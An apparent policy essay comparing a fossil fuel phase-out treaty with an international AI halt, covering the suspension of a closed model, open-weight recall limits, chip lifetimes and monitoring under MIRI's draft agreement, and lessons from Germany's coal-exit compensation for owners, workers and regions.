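Between the second week and the fourth, Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5% while the total rose by about 10%. Developers apparently switched to other models. The data can't show how many left because of the suspension, since GLM-5.2 came out four days after the suspension began and would have attracted users anyway. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. OpenAI had less than 5% of the traffic there, far below its share of the wider market.

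The suspension of Fable 5 shows how quickly a government can have a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) switched off. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* calls it the first time government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model. The cost was fairly small, perhaps because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June but has since recovered, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*.

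The government used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners and are an odd way to recall an unsafe product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models but wanted the law to set out a clear process. A treaty would also need such a process, because other members would be unlikely to accept a recall power that treated their citizens as the risk.

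Fable 5 also returned quickly, because Anthropic still had the weights. Oil companies can also halt production within hours, but when they close a field permanently they plug its wells, which take work and money to reopen. An AI company can restart a stored model as soon as it has free chips. An agreement could require companies to delete the weights of withdrawn models, but an inspector can't prove that nobody kept a copy. Deletion would also prevent researchers from studying a model that had behaved badly. It might be better to keep the weights in encrypted storage that a company could open only with an international inspector's consent, though this too would fail if someone had already copied them.

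### Weights that nobody can recall

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 17 June, while Fable 5 was suspended. It used the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files. If the Chinese government ordered Z.ai to withdraw GLM-5.2, the company could close its own service and remove its download page. But anyone who had already downloaded the weights could still run them and share them.

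Other companies also sell access to open-weight models. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* lists three providers besides the developer for MiniMax M3, another Chinese model, and says that MiniMax promoted its open weights soon after the Fable 5 suspension. Kilo sells access to such models, so it has a reason to praise them. But it is right that customers who run the weights on their own machines do not depend on the developer and need not worry about a sudden shutdown. This independence also makes it harder for a government to withdraw a dangerous model.

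Governments can still limit access to the hardware needed to run a model. A model with 700 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 700 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model requires at least nine chips to hold the weights and a few more to handle conversations. Few individuals own that many, and governments could require the companies that rent out chips to refuse to run a banned model.

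This would reduce the number of people using the model, but some could continue. MIRI's draft exempts clusters of up to sixteen H100s, which is more than enough to run the model in this example. Inspectors would have to watch much smaller clusters to stop people running models than to stop them training new ones. People can also compress a model to fit on fewer chips, with some loss of quality, and many smaller open-weight models run on an ordinary laptop.

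Publishing a model's weights is closer to burning oil than to opening an oil field, because nobody can undo it. To keep the option of withdrawing a model, an agreement has to control the publication of its weights, and that control belongs with the limits on new projects under the first pillar. Under a halt, the open-weight models already in circulation would matter more than they do now, because newer models would no longer make them obsolete.

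### What a phase-out schedule could count

A schedule for withdrawing AI models needs a quantity to reduce, as a schedule for phasing out oil would reduce barrels. The obvious candidates are the number of models in service, the number of people who use them, and the computation used for inference.

Models are the easiest unit to count, but the least useful. In the 26 days from 13 February to 11 March, OpenAI retired at least nine models from ChatGPT, if GPT-5 Instant, GPT-5 Thinking and the three versions of GPT-5.1 each count as one. Measured by the number of models retired, this was a rapid phase-out, yet OpenAI's customers ended up with better models than before. It's also unclear what counts as a model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards, so they could count as one model or two. A count of released models would also miss those that companies keep for their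 own research.

Governments could instead withdraw the most capable models first. This would reverse the industry's usual practice of withdrawing the oldest first, and it might inconvenience fewer people than it seems. Among business customers of the credit card company Ramp, 28% of spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026 went to Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 came third, according to figures that Willison quotes. But someone would have to rank the models, and the ranking depends on the task. A model that is mediocre at conversation may be the best at finding software vulnerabilities.

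Counting users would give heavy and light users equal weight. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German investment article, cites Ramp's finding that 1% of companies provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. On those figures, the average company in the top 1% spends about 400 times as much as the average company in the rest. A government could remove nearly every customer and leave most of the business intact. User counts also leave out AI agents working inside the developers. Mint reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 of them doing research and engineering at any one time in August.

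The computation spent on inference is the closest equivalent to barrels of oil, because it measures how much work the models do. Inspectors could estimate it from the number of chips in a data centre and how heavily they are used. But as the technology improves, the same amount of computation does more work. The table shows what would happen if a treaty halved the permitted computation each year while models needed less of it for the same work.

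| | Computation allowed | Work done if efficiency doubles each year | Work done if efficiency triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After one year | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| After two years | 25 | 100 | 225 |
| After three years | 12.5 | 100 | 338 |

A schedule that looked severe could thus allow AI use to grow. Tokens are no better as a unit, because a limit on them would favour models that reach an answer in fewer words, regardless of their capability. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000.

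A limit on inference could also backfire, because the same chips can train new models. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions because it was short of computing power. When it decided to keep the model, Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, wondered whether the company would have to cut back on training. Under a treaty that limited inference, every chip that stopped serving customers would instead be free for training. Governments should therefore limit inference only if they also limit training.

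All these measures treat using AI to write a student's essay the same as using it to develop a better training method. The case for a phase-out rests mainly on the use of AI in AI research, so a treaty could limit that use directly, for example by capping the share of research that AI leads. It could exempt safety research, which used about 6% of Anthropic's research computation in one week of July. Outside evaluators would have to measure the share led by AI, because a company rating its own work could lower the figure by having staff instruct the models more often, even if the models did just as much.

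## Letting oil fields and AI chips run down

An oil field's output falls once its owner stops investing in it, so cutting oil production does not always require a phase-out schedule. AI chips also wear out. If companies stopped making them, the computing power available for AI might shrink without anyone having to choose which models or users to cut off.

### How fast oil production falls

As oil leaves a field, the underground pressure drops and the rest flows more slowly. Owners can delay the decline by drilling extra wells or pumping in water. The International Energy Agency examined the records of about 15,000 fields and estimated that, without such investment, global oil production would fall by an average of 8% a year over the next decade, and gas production by 9% (*The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates*, 2025).

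Without further investment, output from shale and similar rock, which supplies most American oil, would fall by more than 35% in the first year. Conventional oil fields past their peak have declined by only 5.6% a year because their owners have kept investing. The rate is 1.8% in the Middle East, which has huge onshore fields, and 9.7% in Europe, where many fields are offshore.

At a decline rate of 8% a year, production would fall to 78% of its present level after three years and 43% after ten. A ban on all new investment would therefore partly phase out production even if governments closed no wells. Nearly 90% of the industry's investment in oil and gas production goes to offsetting decline. Argus Media's *Higher spending needed to maintain oil, gas output* (2025) puts the cost at about $500 billion a year, and says $360 billion would have been enough at the decline rates of the 1980s.

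A ban on new fields alone would work more slowly, because owners could still invest in existing ones. A ban on exploration, such as New Zealand's, is slower still, because a new licence takes almost 20 years on average to lead to any production. Evans (2025), in *IEA reiterates 'no new oil and gas needed'*, explains that in the IEA's 1.5°C scenario the world needs no new large conventional projects but still has to invest in existing ones. That scenario also requires demand to fall very quickly, and if it did not, a ban on new fields could cause shortages.

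Natural decline is too slow to keep warming within 1.5°C. If all carbon dioxide emissions fell by 8% a year, the world would emit a total equal to about twelve years of emissions at today's rate, while the remaining carbon budget covers about three and a half years. Countries would still have to close many sites early under the treaty's second pillar.

Geology would also determine which countries' production fell most. Without investment, advanced economies would lose 65% of their output over the decade, while the Middle East and Russia would lose 45%. This partly matches the order Newell and Simms want, in which rich countries go first, but they also put Russia in the first group.

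### How long AI chips last

Owners retire chips because they break or because newer chips would make better use of the same electricity. A ban on new chips would remove the second reason, but chips would still break.

#### Breakage

Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, provides one of the longest records of chip failures. It ran 18,688 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that includes the H100) for nearly seven years. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation by Ege Erdil and colleagues, takes an average time to failure of 2.8 years from this record and assumes that about 30% of computing capacity is lost each year.

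That is probably too pessimistic. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) describes three rounds of rework on the machine, two of them on the GPUs' mechanical assembly. The replacement GPUs that Oak Ridge installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* points out that over 95% of GPUs in the coolest part of Titan's cabinets survived three years. This is hard to reconcile with an average life of 2.8 years, unless the average leaves out most GPUs that never failed or the hotter parts did far worse. Goedecke also mentions a university cluster that ran for six years with a failure rate below 20%, or less than 4% a year, though this is only an anecdote from an internet forum.

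Reported failure rates are higher for recent AI data centres, but they mostly count faults rather than permanent losses of chips. SpaceDaily reports an annual failure rate of 9% from a Meta study of its Llama model. According to the Compute Law Blog, Meta recorded 148 GPU failures and 72 memory failures during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Together they equal 1.3% of the chips, or 9% over a year. Each one disrupted the training, but some were faults in the connections between chips, and a chip can often work again after a restart or a repair. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) found that connection errors did not always stop a job.

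IBM has had hardware failures at a rate of 2% to 5% a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If every failure destroyed a chip, IBM would lose between 22% and 46% of its chips a year, but many failures required repair by the vendor. A ban on new chips would make such repairs harder as vendors ran out of parts.

#### Obsolescence

Chips usually become obsolete for frontier training before they break. Across five chip designs at least as new as Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a design's release and its last use in training a frontier model. Owners then use their old chips for other work. Goedecke cites a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the business had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Google says it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full load.

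An owner might still scrap a working chip if electricity is scarce. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an old chip becomes uneconomic when its power and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its work. A newer B100 reportedly draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times the work, so an owner with a fixed power supply could get two and a half times as much work by switching. Oak Ridge retired its Titan supercomputer for this kind of reason, although it could have kept running.

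Company accounts are better evidence of obsolescence than of breakage. A company spreads the cost of a chip over the years it expects to use it, and a longer period makes its current profits look higher. Amazon lengthened the period for its servers from three years to four in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). The investor Michael Burry thinks chips have a realistic life of only two or three years, while Nvidia defends the industry's estimate of four to six. Fortune (2025) reports Burry's estimate that the largest technology companies will understate the cost of ageing equipment by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. However, a chip can still train a model after its value in the accounts has fallen to zero.

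### Why computing power can grow while chips wear out

Suppose that a share d of all chips breaks each year and nobody replaces them. Suppose also that better methods multiply what each remaining chip can achieve by g each year. Then

effective capacity after t years = starting capacity × ((1 − d) × g)ᵗ.

Suppose d is 15%, which is higher than most of the evidence on breakage suggests, and g is 3, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that MIRI's drafters use. After three years, effective capacity would be (0.85 × 3)³, or about 17, times its starting level, even though nearly 40% of the chips would be gone. If governments froze research completely, g would be 1 and capacity would fall to 0.85³, or about 0.61, of its starting level.

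The loss and the gain cancel out when g equals 1 ÷ (1 − d). With a 15% loss, capacity grows if efficiency rises by more than about 18% a year. The table repeats the calculation for other assumed loss rates and adds a case in which a research ban only partly works and efficiency still rises 1.5-fold a year.

| Assumed yearly loss of chips | Capacity after three years, research frozen | Efficiency rises 1.5-fold a year | Efficiency rises threefold a year | Yearly gain that cancels the loss |
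|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.88 | 3.0 | 24 | 4% |
| 9% | 0.75 | 2.5 | 20 | 10% |
| 15% | 0.61 | 2.1 | 17 | 18% |
| 30% | 0.34 | 1.2 | 9 | 43% |

Even at the 30% loss that Erdil and colleagues assume, capacity grows in every row except where research stops almost entirely. An oil field has no equivalent of g, so after three years a field declining at 8% a year does 78% of its original yearly damage.

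If research were frozen, whether chips ran down faster than oil fields would depend on how often chips fail. If 15% failed each year, the stock would halve in a little over four years, about twice as fast as oil production would without investment. If 4% failed each year, halving would take 17 years. Letting chips wear out is therefore useful only alongside a very effective research ban, and might not help even then.

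### What the draft agreements do with chips

MIRI's drafts would put existing chips under monitoring rather than rely on them wearing out. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it into a facility that inspectors can monitor. The September draft, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, gives three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building as an example of such a cluster.

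Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters would often have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as many cloud customers already do. Each country would update its register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any.

The timetable looks optimistic even by its drafters' estimates. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. But they allow two years for the smallest covered clusters, far longer than the 120-day deadline they drafted.

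Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Production would have to stop wherever inspectors could not track it. It could continue elsewhere, but the November draft would let the Executive Council set a yearly limit, high enough for "replacement of aging chips" and a modest expansion for approved uses.

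Under these articles, governments would know where the chips are and what they are doing, but the number of chips would not fall. If owners can replace every chip that breaks, d is effectively zero. Computing power could even increase without any new chip designs, because an owner might replace a broken A100 with a B100 that does five times the work. The limit on production should therefore be measured in computing power, as the definition of a cluster already is.

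Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement, although those countries could still rent monitored chips in member countries. A non-member without its own chip industry could not replace chips that broke, so the draft lets chips run down only in countries that stay out. Even there, the formula suggests that better methods could outpace the loss. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) similarly proposes letting states import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their AI regulation. Like the draft, this plan controls who has the chips without requiring the total to fall.

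### Old chips would last longer

If a government banned new chips, owners would take better care of the old ones. According to Princeton CITP, working chips become uneconomic because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Under a ban, no better chips would arrive and existing ones would become scarcer, so customers would pay more for the work and owners would keep chips they now scrap. Owners could also improve the cooling. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* found that Titan's GPUs failed more often the farther they were from cool air.

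Chips might break more often as they aged and spare parts ran out, so a constant loss rate is only a rough guide. But a rate based on today's replacement habits or company accounts would probably be too high under a ban.

The drafters can reply that their plan works the same way however long chips last, because inspectors watch a chip for as long as it exists. But one part of the plan does depend on chips having short lives. The notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website give an AI chip's life of "typically only a few years" as a reason to control sales of chips less tightly than sales of chip-making machines. If chips lasted ten years under a halt, a country that joined, bought a large stock and then left would benefit for much longer than the drafters expect. The drafters should probably limit how many chips a new member can buy.

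### Hidden chips

Hidden chips would become more important as the declared stock declined. Suppose a country declares a million chips and hides 10,000, about 1% of the total. If the declared chips wear out at 15% a year while the hidden ones sit unused in a warehouse, the hidden share reaches nearly 5% after ten years. This could matter a great deal if the agreement collapsed and countries started racing again.

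Scher and colleagues care more about the absolute number of hidden chips. By their figures, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day, and 1,000 could do it in about 12 days. They think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Hidden chips would therefore be a problem from the first day, whether or not the declared stock was shrinking.

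Ageing also lets owners cheat by reporting working chips as broken. The drafts count every broken chip as working until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed, and they ban salvaging parts without permission. Governments could also buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret. Certifying destruction is sensible but a lot of work. If a country had a million chips and 15% broke each year, inspectors would have to witness the destruction of 150,000 in the first year. If 1% of the certificates were false, 1,500 chips would be unaccounted for, enough to reach the ban line in about eight days.

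The drafters would look for hidden clusters using manufacturers' sales records, interviews, whistleblowers, satellite images and data on electricity use. They also suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that it is not a secret data centre. They think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 H100s but are unsure about clusters of 1,000. Sales records might be enough to catch a company acting alone. But a government that had spent years planning to cheat could have bought chips through smugglers, and the other members would then depend heavily on spies and whistleblowers.

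### Chips that do useful work

The chips that train frontier models also run services for hospitals, laboratories and ordinary businesses. Scher and colleagues let chip production continue mainly for this reason. If the whole stock ran down, these users would have to compete for the remaining chips, and a company that sells chatbots might get chips that a research laboratory needed.

The argument for getting rid of the chips anyway is that they make it easy to break the agreement quickly. Scher and colleagues accept that without existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needs for superintelligence. They still doubt that the extra time clearly justifies switching off all AI chips, because they think monitoring can work.

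Letting chips wear out would be a poor compromise between keeping them and destroying them. A site with 100,000 H100s can pass the ban line in under three hours. After ten years at an assumed loss of 15% a year, it would have about 20,000 chips left and would need around 14 hours. That would delay a government that wanted to cheat by only about half a day, even though users would have lost four fifths of their computing power.

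The drafts have a better way to separate useful work from dangerous training. Inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between chips, which would let a hospital keep using an existing model but make a large training run impractical. Some post-training needs little communication between chips, so inspectors would still have to check what the chips were doing. If they could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off until they could.

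## Germany's coal exit and who would need support if AI were halted

If governments halted AI while most of the chips still worked, their owners would lose money and some workers would lose their jobs. The third pillar of the fossil fuel treaty, a just transition, would support people in that position. Germany is already trying this with coal. A 2020 law will end coal power by 2038, and the federal government has promised about €50 billion to the companies, regions and workers that depend on it.

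### What Germany promised

In June 2018 the German government appointed a commission, with members from across politics, business and society, to plan the end of coal power. Its plan had to meet the country's climate targets and create economic opportunities in the mining regions, according to Agora Energiewende's *The German Coal Commission*. The members adopted their final report almost unanimously in January 2019. They proposed closing the last coal plants by 2038, with a review in 2032 to consider moving the date to 2035, according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Coal Commission Final Report*.

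| Who receives the money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| RWE, which owns lignite plants and mines in the Rhineland | €2.6 billion | Early closure |
| LEAG, which owns lignite plants and mines in Lusatia, in the east | Up to €1.75 billion | Early closure |
| Coal regions | €41.09 billion by 2038 | Transport, research and other investment |
| Older coal workers | About €5 billion | Income until they draw a pension |

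Lignite is a soft brown coal that gives little heat for its weight, so companies burn it close to the mine. The two lignite payments add up to the €4.35 billion usually reported in the news, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023) confirms both. The €40 billion for the regions is also right but covers only the three main lignite areas. *Neue Datenbank zu Kohlemilliarden* (2026), from IWH, an economic research institute in Halle, lists a little over €1 billion more for smaller coal areas.

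The regions therefore get about four fifths of the money, while the owners and older workers get about a tenth each. WRI's *Germany's "Coal Commission"* puts the number of coal industry workers at about 32,800, so the regional money is about €1.25 million per worker. Most of it will go to roads, railways and laboratories that other people will use too.

Germany treats hard coal differently from lignite. From 2020 to 2026, owners of hard-coal plants could bid in annual auctions for a payment to close early. From 2027 the government can close the remaining plants without paying, so an owner who asks for too much may get nothing. The government thought auctions would not work for lignite, because each plant depends on a neighbouring mine and because RWE and LEAG owned 90% of the capacity. It negotiated with the two companies instead. An AI halt would involve a similarly small number of owners,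 so governments would probably have to negotiate with them too.

### Paying owners for lost profits

Thirteen of RWE's sixteen coal units opened between the early 1960s and the mid-1970s, and RWE would have written off the cost of fourteen by the closing dates in the 2020 law. The two newest, which opened in 2012, would still have been worth about €570 million in its accounts in March 2030, less than a quarter of the €2.6 billion in compensation. The rest must mainly cover lost profits and the extra cost of restoring mines sooner than planned.

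Nobody can measure lost profits, because they depend on what would have happened without the law. To estimate them, the German government had to forecast the price of electricity, the price of permits to emit carbon dioxide, and how long the plants would have run. In 2021 the European Commission, which has to approve large subsidies to companies, doubted all three forecasts. Between 2020 and 2022, permits rose from €25 to €81 a tonne, which reduced the profits of lignite plants, but wholesale electricity rose from about €30 to €235 per megawatt-hour, which raised them by much more.

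Critics thought the payments much too high. *Assessment of the planned compensation payments for decommissioning German lignite power plants* (Matthes, Hermann and Mendelevitch, 2020) called for a published rule instead of flat sums. The think tank Ember's *Germany's flawed assumptions behind €4.4bn lignite compensation* (2021) examined the government's formula, which Greenpeace had obtained through an information request. The formula assumed that closing a plant and its mine early would save none of the fixed costs. According to the analysis that Greenpeace published, allowing for some savings would halve the total to €2.1 billion. Paying for three years of lost profits instead of four or five would alone cut it to €2.8 billion. Clean Energy Wire reports that Ember's changes together reduced the total to €343 million, about a thirteenth of what the government had agreed to pay.

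The European Commission reached the opposite conclusion about RWE in December 2023, finding that the company's lost profits were "measurably higher" than the compensation, according to DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit*. High electricity prices probably explain much of the difference. By then, RWE had also agreed to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038 for no extra money, in return for running two older ones 15 months longer. Both calculations could have been reasonable when they were made, which is a good argument against fixing such a payment years in advance.

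#### Plants that might have closed anyway

The most common criticism is that Germany is paying for plants that would have lost money anyway. The evidence on LEAG is mixed. The European Commission called the company's plants "currently profitable" when it approved the payment to LEAG in November 2025 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*). Two months later, LEAG announced that it would close the Welzow-Süd mine in 2030, three years early. taz's *Ende für den Tagebau in Sichtweite* reports that the company blamed wind and solar power for making coal less profitable. So at least some of coal's decline would have happened without the law.

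The LEAG agreement deals with this better than the RWE one. It first covers the fixed costs of closing early, such as support for employees and extra work on the mines. A formula will then determine the lost profits when each plant closes, and the total cannot exceed €1.75 billion. If coal has become unprofitable by then, the government should owe less. According to Linklaters (2025), LEAG's law firm, the parties signed the contract on 11 December 2025, and the first instalment was due at the end of that month.

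Another worry is that LEAG might take the compensation and leave the public to restore the land. Greenpeace's energy expert, Karsten Smid, estimates that restoration will cost about €10 billion, while taz reports that the two funds set aside for it hold about €1 billion each. The Greens and environmental groups want the compensation held in trust. Lars Katzmarek, a regional politician who used to work for LEAG, replies that some of the compensation pays to retrain employees for new jobs.

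#### Buying off lawsuits

Lawyers also disagree about whether Germany owed the companies anything. ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, argues that the law redefined the limits of the owners' property rights without taking their property, which in principle requires no compensation. Lexxion published the opposing case, drawn from a legal opinion for LEAG. Germany's constitutional court had ruled part of the law closing nuclear plants unconstitutional because it lacked adequate compensation, so a promise not to sue was valuable to the government. Experts at a parliamentary hearing were just as divided, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Legal opinions over legitimacy of Germany's lignite compensation vary widely*.

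RWE and LEAG gave up their right to sue in the deal, so the payment covered a settlement and a fixed timetable as well as replacing profits. This makes the payment easier to defend, but it could also be inflated more easily, because nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much the companies would have won in court.

### What the money achieved

The regional money has been slow to arrive. By the end of 2024 the government had paid out €2.2 billion, or 5.5% of the budget, according to an official evaluation summarised in *Kohleausstiegsförderung* (Holtemöller, Schmidt and Titze, 2025). That was just over a fifth of what it would have paid by then if it had spread the budget evenly over the years to 2038. Railways and research centres take years to plan, and Holtemöller and colleagues expect results only in the medium to long term. Only one of 29 rail projects was complete, the station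 at Bitterfeld, according to the Green politician Paula Piechotta, quoted in *Kaum Schienenausbau in Kohleregionen* (dts Nachrichtenagentur, 2026).

Most economic measures in the coal regions have improved since the programme began, but unemployment has risen in all of them since 2019. We can't infer much about the programme from either change, because unemployment has risen across Germany and most of the mines are still open. In simulations by Holtemöller and colleagues, the coal exit without any support would make economic output about 2.3% lower than it would otherwise be in Lusatia, and about 1.4% lower in the Rhineland. These are modest losses for a whole region, though a village next to a power plant could lose much more.

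Five cities and districts have received about 57% of the approved money. Holtemöller and colleagues defend this, arguing that money does more good where people can use it, but it leaves people in some coal towns feeling cheated. The power plant at Boxberg in Saxony employed 4,500 people in 1990 and about 550 last year. The head of its works council told TAG24 (*In Boxberg steht Deutschlands größtes Kraftwerk*) that Boxberg had always come away empty-handed. Meier and Kelch report in *Kohleausstieg in der Lausitz* that people in Brandenburg are happier, partly because they can see new industry, including a railway works in Cottbus that plans to employ 1,200.

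#### Early retirement

The payments go to workers aged 58 or over who lose their jobs, for up to five years until they can draw a pension. Eurofound, an EU research agency, estimates that about 20,000 people are eligible. If all of them claimed, €5 billion would come to about €250,000 each.

*Coal phase-out could be cheaper than currently implemented in Germany* (2024), from the Berlin climate research institute MCC, describes a study of about 10,000 lignite mining workers. The study found that miners lose income mostly because their next job pays less and is less secure, and only secondarily because they are out of work. It estimated their total loss at €1.5 billion if coal ends in 2038 and €2.2 billion if it ends in 2030. The early-retirement scheme will spend €1.6 billion on this group, about as much as the whole loss from a 2038 exit, but pays nothing to middle-aged miners, who lose the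 most. Much of the money replaces pensions that the companies would otherwise have paid. MCC's *Coal power companies to profit from early-retirement programme* (2019) had warned about this before the law passed.

The researchers prefer wage insurance. If a miner took a job that paid less, the state would make up the difference for five years. It would cost about €0.6 billion and remove almost all of the loss, because people would have a reason to keep working. This is the most useful idea in the German debate for designing support under an AI treaty, but it works only if there are other jobs to take.

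Even the timetable for Germany's coal exit is uncertain. A government review of the exit was due on 15 August 2026, but dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Ministerium verschiebt Bericht zum Kohleausstieg in NRW* (2026) reports that the economics ministry postponed it until it knows the results of tenders for new gas plants.

### The same groups under an AI halt

No published AI agreement includes a support package like Germany's, so any estimate of what one would cost has to start from assumptions. The groups needing support would be similar to those in Germany's coal exit, but the amounts would be very different.

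#### Owners

Tom's Hardware reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. The 2026 figure is about 145 times Germany's lignite payments of about $5 billion, and more than twelve times the whole German package, which runs until 2038.

If governments stopped the training of new models but left existing ones in use, data centres could still earn money by running them, so a halt would not turn all AI infrastructure into stranded assets. Companies would lose the most on half-built sites and on chips they had bought to train models larger than the treaty allows.

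AI equipment is also much newer than Germany's lignite plants, but its owners write it off much faster. Suppose the four companies bought each year's equipment at the end of the year and wrote it off evenly over five years, and a halt on training destroyed 30% of the equipment's remaining value. The table shows their loss if the halt began at the end of 2026, or if it began later and they bought nothing more after 2026.

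| Notice before the halt | Cost not yet written off | Loss at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,053 billion | $316 billion |
| One year | $826 billion | $248 billion |
| Two years | $599 billion | $180 billion |
| Three years | $372 billion | $112 billion |
| Four years | $145 billion | $44 billion |

These figures are rough, because some of this spending has nothing to do with AI and buildings last longer than five years. Giving companies notice still saves a lot of money, as it does with coal. But with AI, notice is also dangerous, because companies could use the time to train the models the treaty was meant to prevent. Stopping new construction at once would not prevent this, because companies could use their existing sites.

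Lost profits would be an even worse basis for paying AI companies than for paying German coal companies, because an AI company could support very different claims with forecasts that no one could prove wrong. At the 7.5% discount rate that the German government used, a company expecting $10 billion of profit a year for ten years would be owed about $69 billion. If it expected that profit to grow by 30% a year, it would be owed about $253 billion.

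#### Claims in court

American courts usually let governments reduce the value of property through regulation without paying the owner, unless the owner loses the property itself or all economic use of it. A company that could still use its data centre to serve customers would therefore have a fairly weak case for compensation.

Foreign investors may have another way to seek compensation. Many countries have signed treaties that let foreign companies bring claims against a government before a panel of private arbitrators, a process called investor-state arbitration. The Swedish company Vattenfall used it against Germany over the nuclear phase-out, and in 2021 Germany settled by agreeing to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion. While RWE was waiting for compensation in Germany, it brought a claim against the Netherlands over the Dutch ban on coal power, but later dropped it.

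American technology companies own data centres in many countries and could bring similar claims where a treaty allows them. A small country might then hesitate to join an AI agreement. The simplest remedy would be a clause in which members agree that investors can't use arbitration to challenge steps the agreement requires.

#### Workers

Construction workers would probably be the largest group. If a quarter of the $725 billion goes to buildings, power and cooling, that is about $180 billion a year. The American construction industry employs roughly one person for every $260,000 of work, so this spending would support about 700,000 jobs. The true number is probably much lower, because much of the money goes to expensive equipment and some of the sites are outside the United States. Even half of 700,000 would be about ten times the workforce of Germany's coal industry.

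Most of these people would be easier to help than miners. An electrician who wires data centres can also wire hospitals and factories, and already expects to move when a project ends. But a sudden halt would put many of these workers out of work in the same month, often in small towns with no other large project.

Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the best-known companies in the AI chip supply chain, together employ somewhat under 200,000 people. Many of them work on products for uses other than AI, such as phones and cars. MIRI's draft would also let factories keep making replacements for worn-out chips, so a large share of these workers would keep their jobs.

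The laboratories have far fewer workers, but compensating them would be expensive. If each of the 5,000 or so technical staff in Scher and colleagues' estimate took a job that paid $500,000 less, full wage insurance for five years would cost $12.5 billion. Voters would not accept that, and a low cap on payments would be enough if the only goal were to prevent hardship. But MIRI also aims to keep researchers from moving to countries outside the agreement, which might justify generous payments to the few hundred whose departure would matter most.

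#### Regions

Loudoun County in northern Virginia has the world's best-known cluster of data centres and gets roughly a third of its revenue from them. Much of this comes from a yearly tax on the computers inside, whose taxable value falls as they age.

Suppose a county taxes computers at 50% of their purchase price in the first year, and at ten percentage points less each year until the rate reaches 10%. If owners replace a fifth of their computers every year, the average rate is 30%. If they stop replacing them, every computer is taxed at 10% four years later, and the county has lost two thirds of its revenue from the tax while the data centres are still running. An agreement that let owners replace old chips would avoid most of the loss.

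Loudoun is also one of the richest counties in the United States, so it has a weaker claim to support than Lusatia. It could reasonably ask for payments that shrink over a few years while it adjusted its budget. A poorer town that had borrowed to build roads and water pipes for a data centre would have a stronger claim than Loudoun, especially if the halt left the site unfinished.

Germany's government had 18 years to close the coal industry and still struggled to spend the support money on time, but AI companies could stop training models within days. Support would have to go through existing systems, such as unemployment insurance and grants to local governments, because new research centres would open long after the people who needed work had left.

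#### Users

Firms that have reorganised around AI would lose little if existing models stayed in use. They might have to pay more for computing power, and those that had counted on better models might have to hire people they had hoped to do without. If the agreement also withdrew models, a notice period would help users more than money would, except perhaps for people personally attached to a particular model. Germany's coal commission also considered users, and proposed about €2 billion a year in relief on electricity grid fees, which was a sensible way to keep households from turning against the plan.

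### Jobs that more AI may cost

Coal miners lose their jobs when their industry shrinks, whereas many people fear losing theirs because the AI industry keeps growing. An AI halt would harm some workers and protect others, and the protected group may be much larger.

The best-known evidence of job losses from AI comes from payroll records covering millions of American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses these records to compare occupations in which AI can do more of the work with those in which it can do less. It finds no sign of widespread job losses, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed ones, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. There is no comparable gap for experienced workers.

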